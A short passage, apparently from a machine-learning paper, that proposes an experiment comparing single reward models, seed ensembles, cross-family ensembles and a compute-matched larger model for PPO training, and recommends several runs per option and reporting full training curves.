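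For reinforcement learning, the most informative experiment would compare a single reward model from the policy's lineage, an ensemble from that lineage trained with different seeds, an ensemble from different families, and one larger model that takes as much compute to run as the ensembles. Each option would need several training runs, because even reward models with the same listed settings led to PPO results almost a point apart. Researchers should report the whole training curve, not just the best checkpoint, and measure quality with exact answers or human ratings where possible.
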